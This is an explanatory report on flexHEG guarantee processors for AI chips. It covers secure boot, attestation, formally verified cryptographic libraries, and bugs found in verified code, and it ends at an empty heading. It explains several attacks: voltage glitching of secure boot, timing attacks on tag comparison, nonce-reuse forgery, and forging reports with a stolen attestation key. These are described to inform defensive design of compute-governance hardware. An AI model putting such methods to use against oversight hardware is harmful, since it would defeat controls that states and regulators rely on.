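# Verified cryptography and formally analysed attestation in guarantee processors for AI chips

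## What is a guarantee processor, and what does it need cryptography for?

A guarantee processor is a small computer that would sit beside an AI chip, observe how the owner uses the chip, and report on that use or limit it. "AI chip" here means an accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, which is a specialised processor that data centres use to train and run large AI models. Cryptography would let a distant party check the guarantee processor's reports without visiting the data centre or seeing the owner's code or data. It would also control which software the guarantee processor runs.

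*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, 2025) sets out one detailed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The original concept was Dalrymple's, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the work. The design is meant for use in international agreements. States that fear one another's AI programmes may want evidence of restraint, but there is no inspector they would all trust with the details.

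In the design, each AI chip (or a group of them) sits with its memory inside a secure enclosure, a physical barrier that reveals tampering or responds to it. The guarantee processor sits in the same enclosure, between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read instructions and data as they pass and encrypt whatever leaves. Its design would be open source, so that one government could audit a processor that a rival had built. Breaking into the enclosure would trigger a separate circuit that erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the processor's reports. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the network card is the most promising place for an outside developer to put the guarantee processor, because much of the traffic between AI chips already runs through that card and a data centre can replace it with another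 maker's.

### Reporting on the past, restricting the future

The simpler use of a guarantee processor is verification. The device signs a statement about what the chip has done, and the recipient decides how to respond. For example, the statement could cover the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Each guarantee processor would attach a receipt to the data it passes on, recording how much computation went into that data, and later processors would combine the receipts. The developer could then show that the model took fewer than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure or the training method.

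The guarantee processor can also enforce rules held in the device's firmware (its built-in, low-level software) by blocking any computation that would break them, such as a training run above a certain size. It cannot rely on an off switch operated from outside, since the owner controls what reaches the device and could block the signal. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest licences that expire, so that the chip stops if no renewal arrives, whatever the reason. They also describe an intermediate option, the binding commitment, in which owners place their own chips under a rule for a fixed term and cannot lift it early.

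For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering, so that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. But a guarantee about the future needs an enclosure that disables the AI chip before an attacker can get at the rules or the keys. Otherwise an owner could make the promise and then cut the guarantee processor out once the promise became inconvenient.

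Dalrymple originally envisioned devices that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves, report to no authority, and contain no software bugs or physical weak points. Dalrymple and co-authors retreated from this in the 2025 proposal. They thought it implausible that anyone could justify so much trust in a technology before it had been widely used, and they expected early versions to need occasional physical inspections.

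FlexHEG is still a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) came out in an interim version in August 2024, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) still described a "proposed technology" the following April. By then, an early prototype measured an accelerator's power consumption. Petrie and Aarne estimated that designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and hoped for deployment at scale by 2027. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, calls for a three-year programme of about $30 million to reach a mature prototype.

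Some funding and products now exist for technology related to guarantee processors. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million, is about AI agents that deal securely with one another, but ARIA has said that its scope includes research on tamper-resistant hardware. The company TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by Jonathan H. In November 2026, AMD introduced chips with a layer of sensors bonded across the back of the silicon. Sugue (2026) reported in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that these chips will not start if someone removes or tampers with the layer. This is progress on the enclosure, but it does not supply the guarantee processor inside.

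### The cryptographic parts

A *hash function* takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A device can therefore store the 32-byte hash of a firmware image and use it later to recognise the full image of many megabytes.

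Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The holder keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. To make a *digital signature* on a message m, the holder computes σ = Sign(private key, m). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, m, σ), which returns yes or no. Without the private key, a forger should have no practical chance of finding a σ that passes.

A *message authentication code* does a similar job with a single secret key k that both sides hold. The sender attaches a short tag, t = MAC(k, m), and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. This is far faster than signing, which matters on links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne would protect traffic between devices with AES-GCM, a standard algorithm that encrypts and authenticates together. They give each sending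 device one key that all its recipients share, so a compromised recipient could forge messages from the sender. To address this, they would have the sender periodically sign a hash of what it has already sent.

A signature shows that the holder of some private key approved a message, but not who the holder is. To identify the holder, the recipient can use a *certificate*, which is a signed statement from a party they already trust that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or device. A chip maker could issue one for every guarantee processor it ships.

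### From power-on to a signed report

Four functions use these parts. *Secure boot* starts only firmware whose signature verifies against a key anchored in the hardware. *Measured boot* records a hash of each layer of firmware as it starts, so that others can later learn what ran, but it doesn't block anything by itself. *Rollback protection* rejects firmware or policy that is correctly signed but older than a version the device has already recorded. Without it, an attacker could reinstall an old release that has a known security hole and a signature that is still valid. In *remote attestation*, the device sends a distant party a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running.

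Suppose a developer has told a foreign regulator that a model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. In a typical arrangement, one device would go through these steps:

1. When the power comes on, the guarantee processor runs a small program from read-only memory. The factory fixed this program in the silicon, along with the public key for checking firmware (or a hash of it), and no update can change either.
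2. The program loads the next layer of firmware from ordinary storage and checks its signature. If the check fails, the device stops. In a flexHEG the signature might have to come from several governments together.
3. It compares the firmware's version with a monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise but never fall. Version 6 against a counter at 7 also stops the device.
4. It writes the firmware's hash into a protected register and hands over control. Each layer does the same for the next one, down to the file that contains the current policy.
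5. The firmware, now running, counts operations while the model trains.
6. The regulator acts as verifier, the party that checks the attestation, and sends the device a fresh random number (a nonce). The device uses its attestation key, a private key that it holds for this purpose, to sign a message containing the nonce, the recorded hashes and the claim about the training run.
7. The verifier checks the device's certificate, the signature and the nonce, and looks up the hashes in a list of approved firmware.

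The number the regulator cares about appears only in steps 5 and 6, and it is only as trustworthy as the code that counted it. The recorded hashes tie the signature to that code. Without them, the regulator would learn only that a genuine device signed something. The nonce stops the owner from submitting a report that the device made months ago. Anyone who has copied the attestation key can forge a report without a device by writing any total, adding the expected hashes and signing the result.

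### An owner who may be the adversary

Phones and servers already use these functions, mostly to protect owners from thieves and malicious software. Games consoles are closer to the flexHEG case because their makers want to stop customers from running pirated games, but console makers don't have to plan for a customer with the resources of a national laboratory.

In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) says that owners should be able to rely on the device for confidentiality (nobody else reads their data) and integrity (nobody alters it). The governing authority should be able to rely on its control of availability, meaning whether a given computation can run at all, "regardless of what the owner tries to do". The device therefore has to protect the owner's secrets and also hold a few that the owner can't read.

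The owner, meanwhile, has physical access to the device, for years if necessary. A talk abstract for BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, names flexHEG as a setting where encryption and secure boot may not be enough, because an adversary with time to image or modify a chip can extract secrets while the chip stores or uses them. Other attacks are cheaper. Petrie and Aarne describe a common one on secure boot that doesn't require breaking the cryptography. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage exactly when the chip checks the signature, which causes an unprotected chip to accept the firmware. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

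How far owners will go depends on whether they mind being caught. Petrie and Aarne call an adversary covert if it will cheat only where it can escape detection, and overt if it will break the rules openly. They treat an AI company under domestic regulation as covert. The company would limit a plot to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, and random inspections would limit physical tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. (The Volkswagen emissions fraud, their example of such cheating, involved dozens of employees.) A state under a verification treaty is covert too, but it could assign hundreds of specialists, and it might have planted a weakness in the device while helping to design it. If the treaty relies on rules built into the chips, a state may also turn overt. It could then break seals without worrying about detection, put thousands of experts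 to work on the machines in its own data centres, and use any method they found on the entire fleet.

The number of devices an attacker must break also matters. Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may require breaking only one device, while escaping a licensing rule could require breaking thousands or millions. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask that circumvention cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances, rather than that security be perfect. This seems the right test, though nobody can yet quantify the cost.

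### Three things people mean by "proved secure"

Proofs can completely remove some of these weaknesses but have no effect on others. It helps to specify what has to be proved, because the same phrase is used for three separate results.

**The code matches its specification.** This kind of proof shows that a program agrees, on every possible input, with a precise description of what it should compute, such as the published definition of SHA-256. It does not show that the description itself is right. Software called a proof tool checks each step of the argument. Such proofs often also establish that the program never reads or writes outside its own memory, which rules out the buffer overflows that attackers use to take over firmware.

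**The protocol meets its goals in a symbolic model.** A protocol is an exchange of messages, like the regulator's request and the device's reply. A symbolic model assumes that the cryptography is perfect and that the attacker controls the whole network. The attacker can read, block, replay and recombine messages, but can produce a signature only by obtaining the private key. The analyst states a goal, such as "if the verifier accepts a report, the device made it after the verifier sent the nonce", and a tool looks for any sequence of steps that violates it. If the nonce is removed from the exchange above, the tool finds the replay attack. It can't find bugs in the code, because the model contains no code.

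**Breaking the scheme would mean solving a hard problem.** This kind of proof concerns the cryptographic algorithm. Schnorr signatures, which are closely related to the widely used Ed25519, are an example. The private key is a number x and the public key is y = g^x, in a group where recovering x from y (the discrete logarithm problem) appears infeasible. To sign m, the signer picks a random r, computes R = g^r and c = H(R, m), and publishes R and s = r + cx. The verifier checks that g^s = R·y^c.

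Suppose someone has an algorithm that forges these signatures. The proof treats the hash function as a source of random outputs. Running the forger twice, with the same R but different outputs c₁ and c₂, gives s₁ = r + c₁x and s₂ = r + c₂x. Subtracting gives the private key, x = (s₁ − s₂)/(c₁ − c₂). An efficient forger would therefore provide an efficient way to compute discrete logarithms. Nobody knows of one for ordinary computers, though nobody has proved that none exists. A large quantum computer could compute them efficiently, which is why Petrie and Aarne want guarantee processors to use quantum-resistant signatures.

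One kind of proof helps little with another. If a faulty random number generator ever gives a device the same r for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can compute its private key by the same subtraction, even if the discrete logarithm problem is still hard and the signing code matches its specification line by line.

Dalrymple is confident about the software side. In the talk, Dalrymple cites HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, as having shown between 2013 and 2017 that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs", and says that with the best possible attack against the best possible defence, "the defender just wins". On this view, a great deal of labour remains, such as writing and verifying Nvidia drivers for seL4 (an operating-system kernel that already has a machine-checked proof), but AI could do much of it. This is probably right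 about the bugs that a specification excludes. But the proposal that Dalrymple co-wrote two months later is more guarded about the permanent bottom layer of firmware, which no update could repair. It describes getting that layer perfectly correct at the first attempt as "quite difficult".

Dalrymple is much less sure about the hardware, calling it "less clearly possible" to secure against electromagnetic and physical attack. Dalrymple does argue in the talk that a secure enclosure could exist, because any signal that escapes a device has to cross the surface around it and weakens with distance, so designers should be able to list the ways out and mask each one with noise. But Dalrymple grants that parts of the problem remain unsolved. Based on the public literature, Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available now.

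## What does a verified cryptographic library prove?

A guarantee processor needs code that hashes, encrypts and signs. Programmers normally take such code from a library, but these libraries have bugs. The maintainers of OpenSSL, one of the most widely used, reported 11 security flaws in its core cryptographic routines in less than two years from the start of 2016, according to *HACL∗* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017). Six were memory errors, three leaked secrets through timing and two were mistakes in arithmetic on large numbers.

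The same researchers wrote HACL*, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs that exclude all three kinds of flaw. The star refers to F*, a programming language in which one file can hold both a program and a proof about it. Researchers at Inria (the French computer science institute), Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University developed HACL* as part of Project Everest, which began in 2016 and aimed to verify the software behind secure web connections.

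### From a standard to C code

Work on each algorithm starts with a specification. The US standards body NIST defines SHA-256 in a 25-page document of text and pseudocode, which the HACL* team rewrote as 70 lines of F*. This version is a purely mathematical function, short enough for a reader to compare with the standard by eye. It also runs, so the team could test it on published examples. Neither check proves that the F* version matches the standard, and the usual examples have gaps. For instance, they include no 55-byte message, which is the longest that fits into a single 64-byte block with its padding and therefore a good test for padding mistakes.

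The team then wrote the code itself in Low*, a restricted part of F* that translates directly to C. Every function has a contract that states what must be true before the call, for example that two arrays exist in memory and don't overlap. The contract also states what is true afterwards, namely which arrays the function has changed and that their new contents equal what the specification would compute. F* checks the code against the contract, and passes most of the arithmetic to an automatic solver called Z3. For SHA-256, the code and its annotations take 622 lines, which yield 313 lines of C. Appel's earlier proof for C code adapted from OpenSSL's took about 9,000 lines in another proof tool.

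Code that passes verification stays within its own memory (memory safety) and matches its specification on every input (*functional correctness*). None of its branches or memory addresses depend on a secret (*secret independence*).

A translator called KaRaMeL (originally KreMLin) then erases the proofs and turns what remains into readable C. *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F∗* (2017) gives a proof on paper that the translation preserves these properties. The C code marks the verification boundary, the line between what someone has proved and what users take on trust. Users have to trust the specification, F*, Z3, KaRaMeL itself and whichever compiler turns the C into machine code. They can reduce what they have to trust by choosing CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but most prefer GCC or Clang because they produce faster code.

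HACL* is now in production use. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026), in *Project Everest*, count about 245,000 lines of source, from which the tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly (human-readable machine instructions). Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python, the WireGuard VPN and mbedTLS (a library for small devices) all run some of this code. The assembly comes from a sister tool, Vale. A third component, EverCrypt, puts the two behind one interface and picks the fastest version that the processor supports. Choosing between versions is safe because both match the same specification. The project's manual, *A High Assurance Cryptographic Library*, still describes all three as ongoing research and asks anyone planning production use to talk to the maintainers first.

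### A multiplication that must not overflow

Ed25519 signatures use arithmetic modulo p = 2^255 − 19, which means that after each multiplication the code keeps only the remainder on division by p. A 64-bit processor cannot hold a 255-bit number in one register, so implementations commonly split it into five pieces, called limbs, of 51 bits each:

a = a₀ + a₁·2^51 + a₂·2^102 + a₃·2^153 + a₄·2^204

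Multiplying a by b works like long multiplication. There are 25 products aᵢbⱼ, and each belongs in column i+j, which has weight 2^(51(i+j)). The columns run from 0 to 8, but a five-limb answer holds only columns 0 to 4.

The shape of p solves this. Since 2^255 = p + 19, the number 2^255 leaves remainder 19 on division by p, and the code can replace 2^255 with 19 wherever it appears. (In the same way, 10 leaves remainder 1 on division by 9, which is why adding up a number's digits shows whether 9 divides it.) A product in column 5 has weight 2^255, so it moves to column 0 with a factor of 19. Column 6 moves to column 1, and so on. Column 0 ends up with

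a₀b₀ + 19·(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁)

Each limb is below 2^51, so each product is below 2^102. The column contains one plain product and four that are multiplied by 19, so its total is below (1 + 4 × 19) × 2^102 = 77 × 2^102. Since 77 is less than 2^7, the total is below 2^109 and fits in the 128-bit integers that C compilers offer on 64-bit machines. The other columns have smaller bounds.

The code still has to cut each total back to a limb of about 51 bits by carrying the excess into the next column. Because carrying is slow, programmers may use the spare bits to postpone it. By the same calculation, column 0 would still fit if the limbs had grown to 60 bits. But if a programmer postpones one carry too many in a long chain of operations, a number can overflow on a tiny fraction of inputs, which random testing would probably never find. Zinzindohoué and colleagues describe carry mistakes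 as the leading cause of wrong results in OpenSSL's cryptographic code. They cite Brumley and others, who used a similar arithmetic bug to recover a private key.

In HACL*, a function's contract limits the size of each limb. If a programmer leaves out a necessary carry, the next function's conditions no longer hold and F* rejects the code. HACL*'s code for Curve25519, a key-exchange algorithm that uses the same p, follows a well-known C implementation by Adam Langley. While working on the proof, the team found that Langley's version performed an unnecessary carry in every multiplication. Removing it made the verified code about 2% faster than the original.

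### A comparison that must not stop early

Suppose a guarantee processor receives a message with a 16-byte authentication tag, the length AES-GCM normally uses. It computes the correct tag and checks whether the two match. The obvious code compares them byte by byte and stops at the first difference.

An attacker who can time the reply can exploit this by sending a forged message with an arbitrary tag and trying all 256 values of the first byte. For 255 of them, the comparison stops at once, but for the correct one it goes on to the second byte and takes slightly longer. The attacker keeps that value and does the same for the next byte. Finding the whole 16-byte tag this way takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 timed guesses, compared with about 2^128 to guess it all at once. Real timings are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each measurement, but a thousand repetitions of each would still bring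 the total to only about four million guesses.

The early exit is functionally correct, since it gives the right answer on every input, but secret independence rules it out. HACL* gives secret integers their own type, and code cannot branch on such a value, use it as an array index or compare two of them to get a true-or-false answer. The library instead provides an equality function that returns a number whose bits are all ones if the inputs match and all zeros if they don't. The programmer has to compare all 16 bytes and combine the results, which takes the same steps wherever the first mismatch is. Only the final yes or no becomes public, and the attacker sees that anyway when the device accepts or rejects the message.

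The theorem behind this states that an attacker who sees the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access cannot tell apart two runs that differ only in their secrets. On most processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, so HACL* doesn't offer it for secrets. Multiplication time also varies on some ARM and older Intel chips. The 2017 proof does not cover those chips, which matters when choosing a small processor core. The proof also does not cover power consumption or data that an attacker reads off a memory bus.

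### Other places to draw the line

HACL*'s proof covers its C code, but attackers time the machine code compiled from it. *Jasmin*, a language close to assembly, narrows this gap. Programmers choose the instructions themselves, and a machine-checked proof shows that the Jasmin compiler preserves the source program's behaviour. Programmers prove the source correct in a separate tool, EasyCrypt, which they can also use to prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a hard problem. *The Last Mile* (2019) shows that compilation preserves both correctness and protection against timing attacks.

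HACL* matches the speed of the fastest unverified C only when an unverified compiler builds it. Jasmin users still have to trust EasyCrypt and a formal model of the processor, and they give up portability. The main Jasmin library, libjade, targets 64-bit x86 processors.

Amazon's *s2n-bignum* library is hand-written in assembly, and the proofs are about those instructions, so they don't depend on a compiler being correct. The proofs use HOL Light, a proof tool containing a model of what each ARM or Intel instruction does. The tool steps through a routine with symbols in place of numbers, and the engineer proves that the right answer is in memory at the end. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) describes how Amazon extended this method to ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, two NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers.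 The assembly routines have 36 proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, which cover correctness, memory safety and constant-time execution. The surrounding C code has 191 proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA, but these establish only memory safety and type safety, not that the C code combines the routines into the right algorithm.

Apple's proofs, from May 2026, do cover the whole algorithm. Its library *corecrypto* runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, and Apple (2026), in *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto*, explains how its engineers connected ML-KEM and ML-DSA code to NIST's text:

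1. They translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptography, and used a tool called SAW to prove that the two match.
2. A translator written by the company Galois converted the Cryptol into Isabelle, a general-purpose proof tool.
3. They translated NIST's standard into Isabelle by hand and proved the two versions equivalent, in more than 50,000 proof steps.
4. For each routine that they had rewritten in ARM assembly for speed, they proved that it does the same as the C routine it replaces.

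Apple's verification work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA, which on rare inputs could have pushed a value out of range and silently produced wrong output. It also exposed an error in another group's published proof, which Apple repaired for the numbers its own code uses. Apple assumes the C compiler is correct, and it tested for leaks of secret information but did not prove that there are none. SAW could not handle every message length for ML-DSA, so ordinary tests cover that part.

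*libcrux*, from the company Cryspen, is written in Rust, whose compiler already prevents most memory errors. This saves a lot of work, since Bhargavan (2025), in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, estimates that memory safety takes 90% of the effort in verifying C and assembly. The tool hax translates the Rust into F*, where the team proves that the program cannot crash and that it computes the right result. The project also uncovered KyberSlash, a timing leak in widely copied code for the algorithm that became ML-KEM. The leak came from dividing a secret number by 3,329. Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal now use libcrux's ML-KEM. But its proofs are less complete than Apple's. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, says that they cover many core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA but not all of the code, and that the bugs found so far were in unverified parts.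 Cryspen assumes that hax, F* and the Rust compiler are correct, and offers no guarantee about side channels in the finished program.

### How much of the proving AI can do

These proofs have required specialists, who are scarce. Verifying Ed25519 took the HACL* team about three person-weeks, even with the proofs for SHA-512 and the underlying arithmetic already done. When Ahman and colleagues verified OpenSSL's assembly for AES-GCM, one of them spent two days convinced that the code was wrong in a corner case before working out why it was correct.

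AI has begun to change how much work these proofs take. Amazon's engineers wrote all their HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. For ML-DSA, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code for a central routine, its proof and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asked for the missing proof. Claude wrote a draft, and an engineer debugged it with Claude's help. The proofs for the routine and its inverse took two weeks. The ML-KEM version of the next routine had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code. This time Claude could run HOL Light itself, and the work took one week, still with a human guiding it. Kostic and Chapman next aim to produce proofs without an existing example to copy.

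This supports Dalrymple's expectation that AI could do much of the verification work, at least where a similar proof exists. It's also a fairly safe way to use AI, because HOL Light rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. A person still has to read the theorem and judge whether it is the one they wanted.

### What exists for a guarantee processor

A guarantee processor would need at least a hash function, authenticated encryption for its links and quantum-resistant signatures. NIST has standardised two general-purpose schemes for such signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

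| Algorithm | Use | Verified implementations | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 | Recognising firmware, measured boot | HACL* in C; Vale in Intel and ARM assembly | The C compiler, for the portable version |
| AES-GCM | Traffic between devices | Vale, through EverCrypt, in Intel assembly | Other processors and dedicated circuits |
| ML-DSA | Signing reports, checking firmware | corecrypto in C and ARM assembly; parts of libcrux and of Amazon's code | No proof that covers both the whole algorithm and its timing |
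| SLH-DSA | Checking firmware | None in HACL*, libcrux, corecrypto or Amazon's project | Everything above the hash function |

SHA-2 is in the best position because the C version runs on almost any processor. AES-GCM is harder because software versions of AES traditionally look up values in a table at a position that depends on the key, which violates secret independence. Vale avoids the table by using Intel's AES instructions, and its first version ran 3,670 times as fast as verified C. A guarantee processor with a different core could not run that code. It would probably need a dedicated AES circuit anyway to keep up with the links between AI chips, and somebody would have to verify that circuit. This is feasible in principle. Apple has used formal proofs on classical cryptography since 2019, including on the hardware unit that performs elliptic-curve operations in its chips.

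Apple's proof for ML-DSA is the most complete, but Apple has released some of the material only under a restricted evaluation licence. That is awkward for an open-source device that rival governments are supposed to build and inspect. SLH-DSA builds its signatures entirely from a hash function, using Merkle trees, which condense many hashes into one. EverCrypt has some of the necessary components, including a verified Merkle tree, but the HACL* team has not combined them into SLH-DSA. Apple considered NIST's other signature schemes and chose ML-DSA.

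### The assumption underneath

All these proofs take the algorithm as given. HACL* includes verified code for RSA signatures, for example. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can sign as the owner. The proof that the code computes RSA correctly would still hold for a key short enough to factor.

The minimum safe length for RSA keys keeps rising. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, 16 days after the previous record, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures under old 1024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys themselves, with fewer resources than before. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure,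 according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. A chip with a short key fixed in its silicon can't switch to a longer one, as a web server can in an afternoon.

Newer schemes carry the same risk. In July 2026, Anthropic published an improved attack, developed by a researcher with Claude Mythos Preview, that recovers private keys in HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard. Four months later it shared a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks do, and those are already far from feasible. But quantum security would grow much more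 slowly with key size than cryptographers had believed. The group expects the attack to improve.

On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though with no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant algorithms, and warned that buying equipment without them could mean costly hardware replacement later. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said they will not publish their methods and that NIST's quantum-resistant standards are unaffected (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

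The review group advises designers to use the highest practical security level, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to make each scheme replaceable. A guarantee processor can replace every scheme except the signature check in its read-only boot program, which is fixed for the life of the chip. The boot program should probably require two signatures on every firmware image, one with ML-DSA and one with SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both lattice-based and hash-based cryptography. The overhead is small, since SLH-DSA signatures take up at most about 50 kilobytes and the device checks them only when it starts. But somebody would first have to write and verify the SLH-DSA code.

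## Where have verified cryptographic libraries still failed?

Verified libraries have had bugs, mostly in code that the proofs don't cover and sometimes in the specifications. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a companion library for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and the other four were in the specifications and proofs.

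Cryspen developed both libraries. Its *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains that it moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off in June 2026, and the latest version of Kobeissi's paper, from the same day, uses the name CE Labs. Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the subject, because Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells audits and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. But several of the bugs also appear in RustSec, a public database of vulnerabilities in Rust code, and Cryspen has fixed many of the bugs.

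### Two platform bugs

The messaging app Signal uses a scheme called a ratchet, which keeps changing the encryption keys so that someone who steals one can read only a few messages. Signal's newer ratchet uses ML-KEM to resist quantum computers, and needed an unusual interface that runs the algorithm in stages. Cryspen supplied this interface and, in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, described its ML-KEM code as formally verified for functional correctness, secret independence and freedom from crashes.

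libcrux has several versions of its main routines: a portable one, and faster ones for processors with vector instructions, which handle many numbers at once. The versions did not agree on byte order. Software can store a two-byte number with either byte first. If one version writes the number 1 as the bytes 01 00, a version that expects the opposite order reads 256. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper, Signal users on several operating systems had messages that they could not decrypt until a fix arrived. A test that writes and reads with the same version would not detect this kind of mistake.

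A different platform bug came to light in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, found that libcrux produced different ML-DSA keys from the same seed on two ARM machines. One machine lacked an instruction that speeds up the SHA-3 hash function, so libcrux ran a substitute routine, which passed the wrong arguments. RustSec's *Incorrect calculation on aarch64* (2025) lists the results as corrupted hashes, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan, who wrote the substitute, said that the newer ARM machines used for testing never ran it.

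Guarantee processors would be especially exposed to this kind of bug because they would probably use a small, unusual core, and Cryspen regularly tests libcrux on only a few mainstream platforms.

### A counter that returned to zero

AES-GCM takes a key, a message and a nonce, which here means a number that must never repeat under the same key. The algorithm turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits S, and combines it with the message P by exclusive-or, which gives the ciphertext C = P ⊕ S. Two messages with the same nonce share the same S, so

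C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper who knows one message can then read the other. Authentication also fails. The tag on a message is T = f(H) ⊕ M, where H is a secret that depends only on the key, M is a mask that depends on the key and nonce, and f is a polynomial with coefficients taken from the ciphertext. When the nonce repeats, the masks cancel:

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = f₁(H) ⊕ f₂(H)

H is the only unknown in this equation, and a polynomial equation has a limited number of solutions, so the attacker can try each one. With H, the attacker can compute the mask for any message they have recorded and put a valid tag on an altered version.

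hpke-rs derived each nonce from a count of the messages so far. The standard allows for a count of almost 2^96, but the library stored it as a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) messages. The code did check for an overflow, but against a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. Rust programs normally crash on overflow in test builds and carry on silently in release builds, so only the released software would have reused nonces. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the bug 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Version 0.6.0 uses a 64-bit counter and refuses to wrap around.

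A guarantee processor could send four billion messages in minutes over its AES-GCM links to other chips, whereas hardly any messaging app would send that many in one session. At 100 gigabytes a second, in packets of 4,096 bytes, a 32-bit counter would run out in about three minutes and a 64-bit counter in about 24,000 years. The owner, who has access to the cables, could record all the traffic, wait for the counter to repeat, and then forge messages between devices. The periodic signatures that Petrie and Aarne propose would expose the forgeries, but only afterwards.

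Even with a larger counter, an owner could force a nonce to repeat by switching the power off and on if the key survived the restart and the counter didn't. The device should therefore agree on new link keys every time it starts. A correctness proof for AES-GCM does not rule out nonce reuse, because it shows only that the output is correct for whatever key and nonce the calling code supplies.

### A specification for the wrong multiplication

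To verify code that uses vector instructions, somebody first has to write down what each instruction does. Cryspen's description of Intel's AVX2 instructions, which it used for ML-DSA, relies on a function that should multiply two 16-bit numbers, x and y. Kobeissi's company reported in *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) that the function returns x² instead, because whoever wrote it typed x twice.

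The same file assumes several facts about the function without proving them, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. For x = 3 and y = 0, the definition gives 9, but the assumed fact gives 0. Together they imply 9 = 0, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including "this code is correct". Proofs that depend on the file are therefore unsound.

The mistake's practical effect is harder to judge. Cryspen had hidden the definition from Z3, the automatic solver, so Z3 used only the stated facts, which are true of ordinary multiplication. This is why nobody noticed the mistake, but it probably also kept Z3 from using the contradiction in a proof. Symbolic Software gives no example of faulty code that passed verification because of the mistake, and the compiled program uses the processor's own multiplication, which is correct.

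Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* traces the other three errors, which were all in the material for ML-KEM. The first was in decompression, which turns a d-bit number x into 3329x/2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for the compression formula just above it. With d = 4, zero therefore decompresses to 1,664/16 = 104 instead of 0. The second error left a step out of encryption. The third was a "proved" statement that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.

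The running code was correct in all three cases. An attempt to prove that it matched the specification should therefore have failed, which would have exposed the first two errors. But the build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking them. The module with the false statement about 12-bit numbers went unchecked because the build skipped slow proofs by default, and Kobeissi found no script or automated test that switched them back on. Cryspen's status page still listed that module as fully verified.

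### Five kinds of failure

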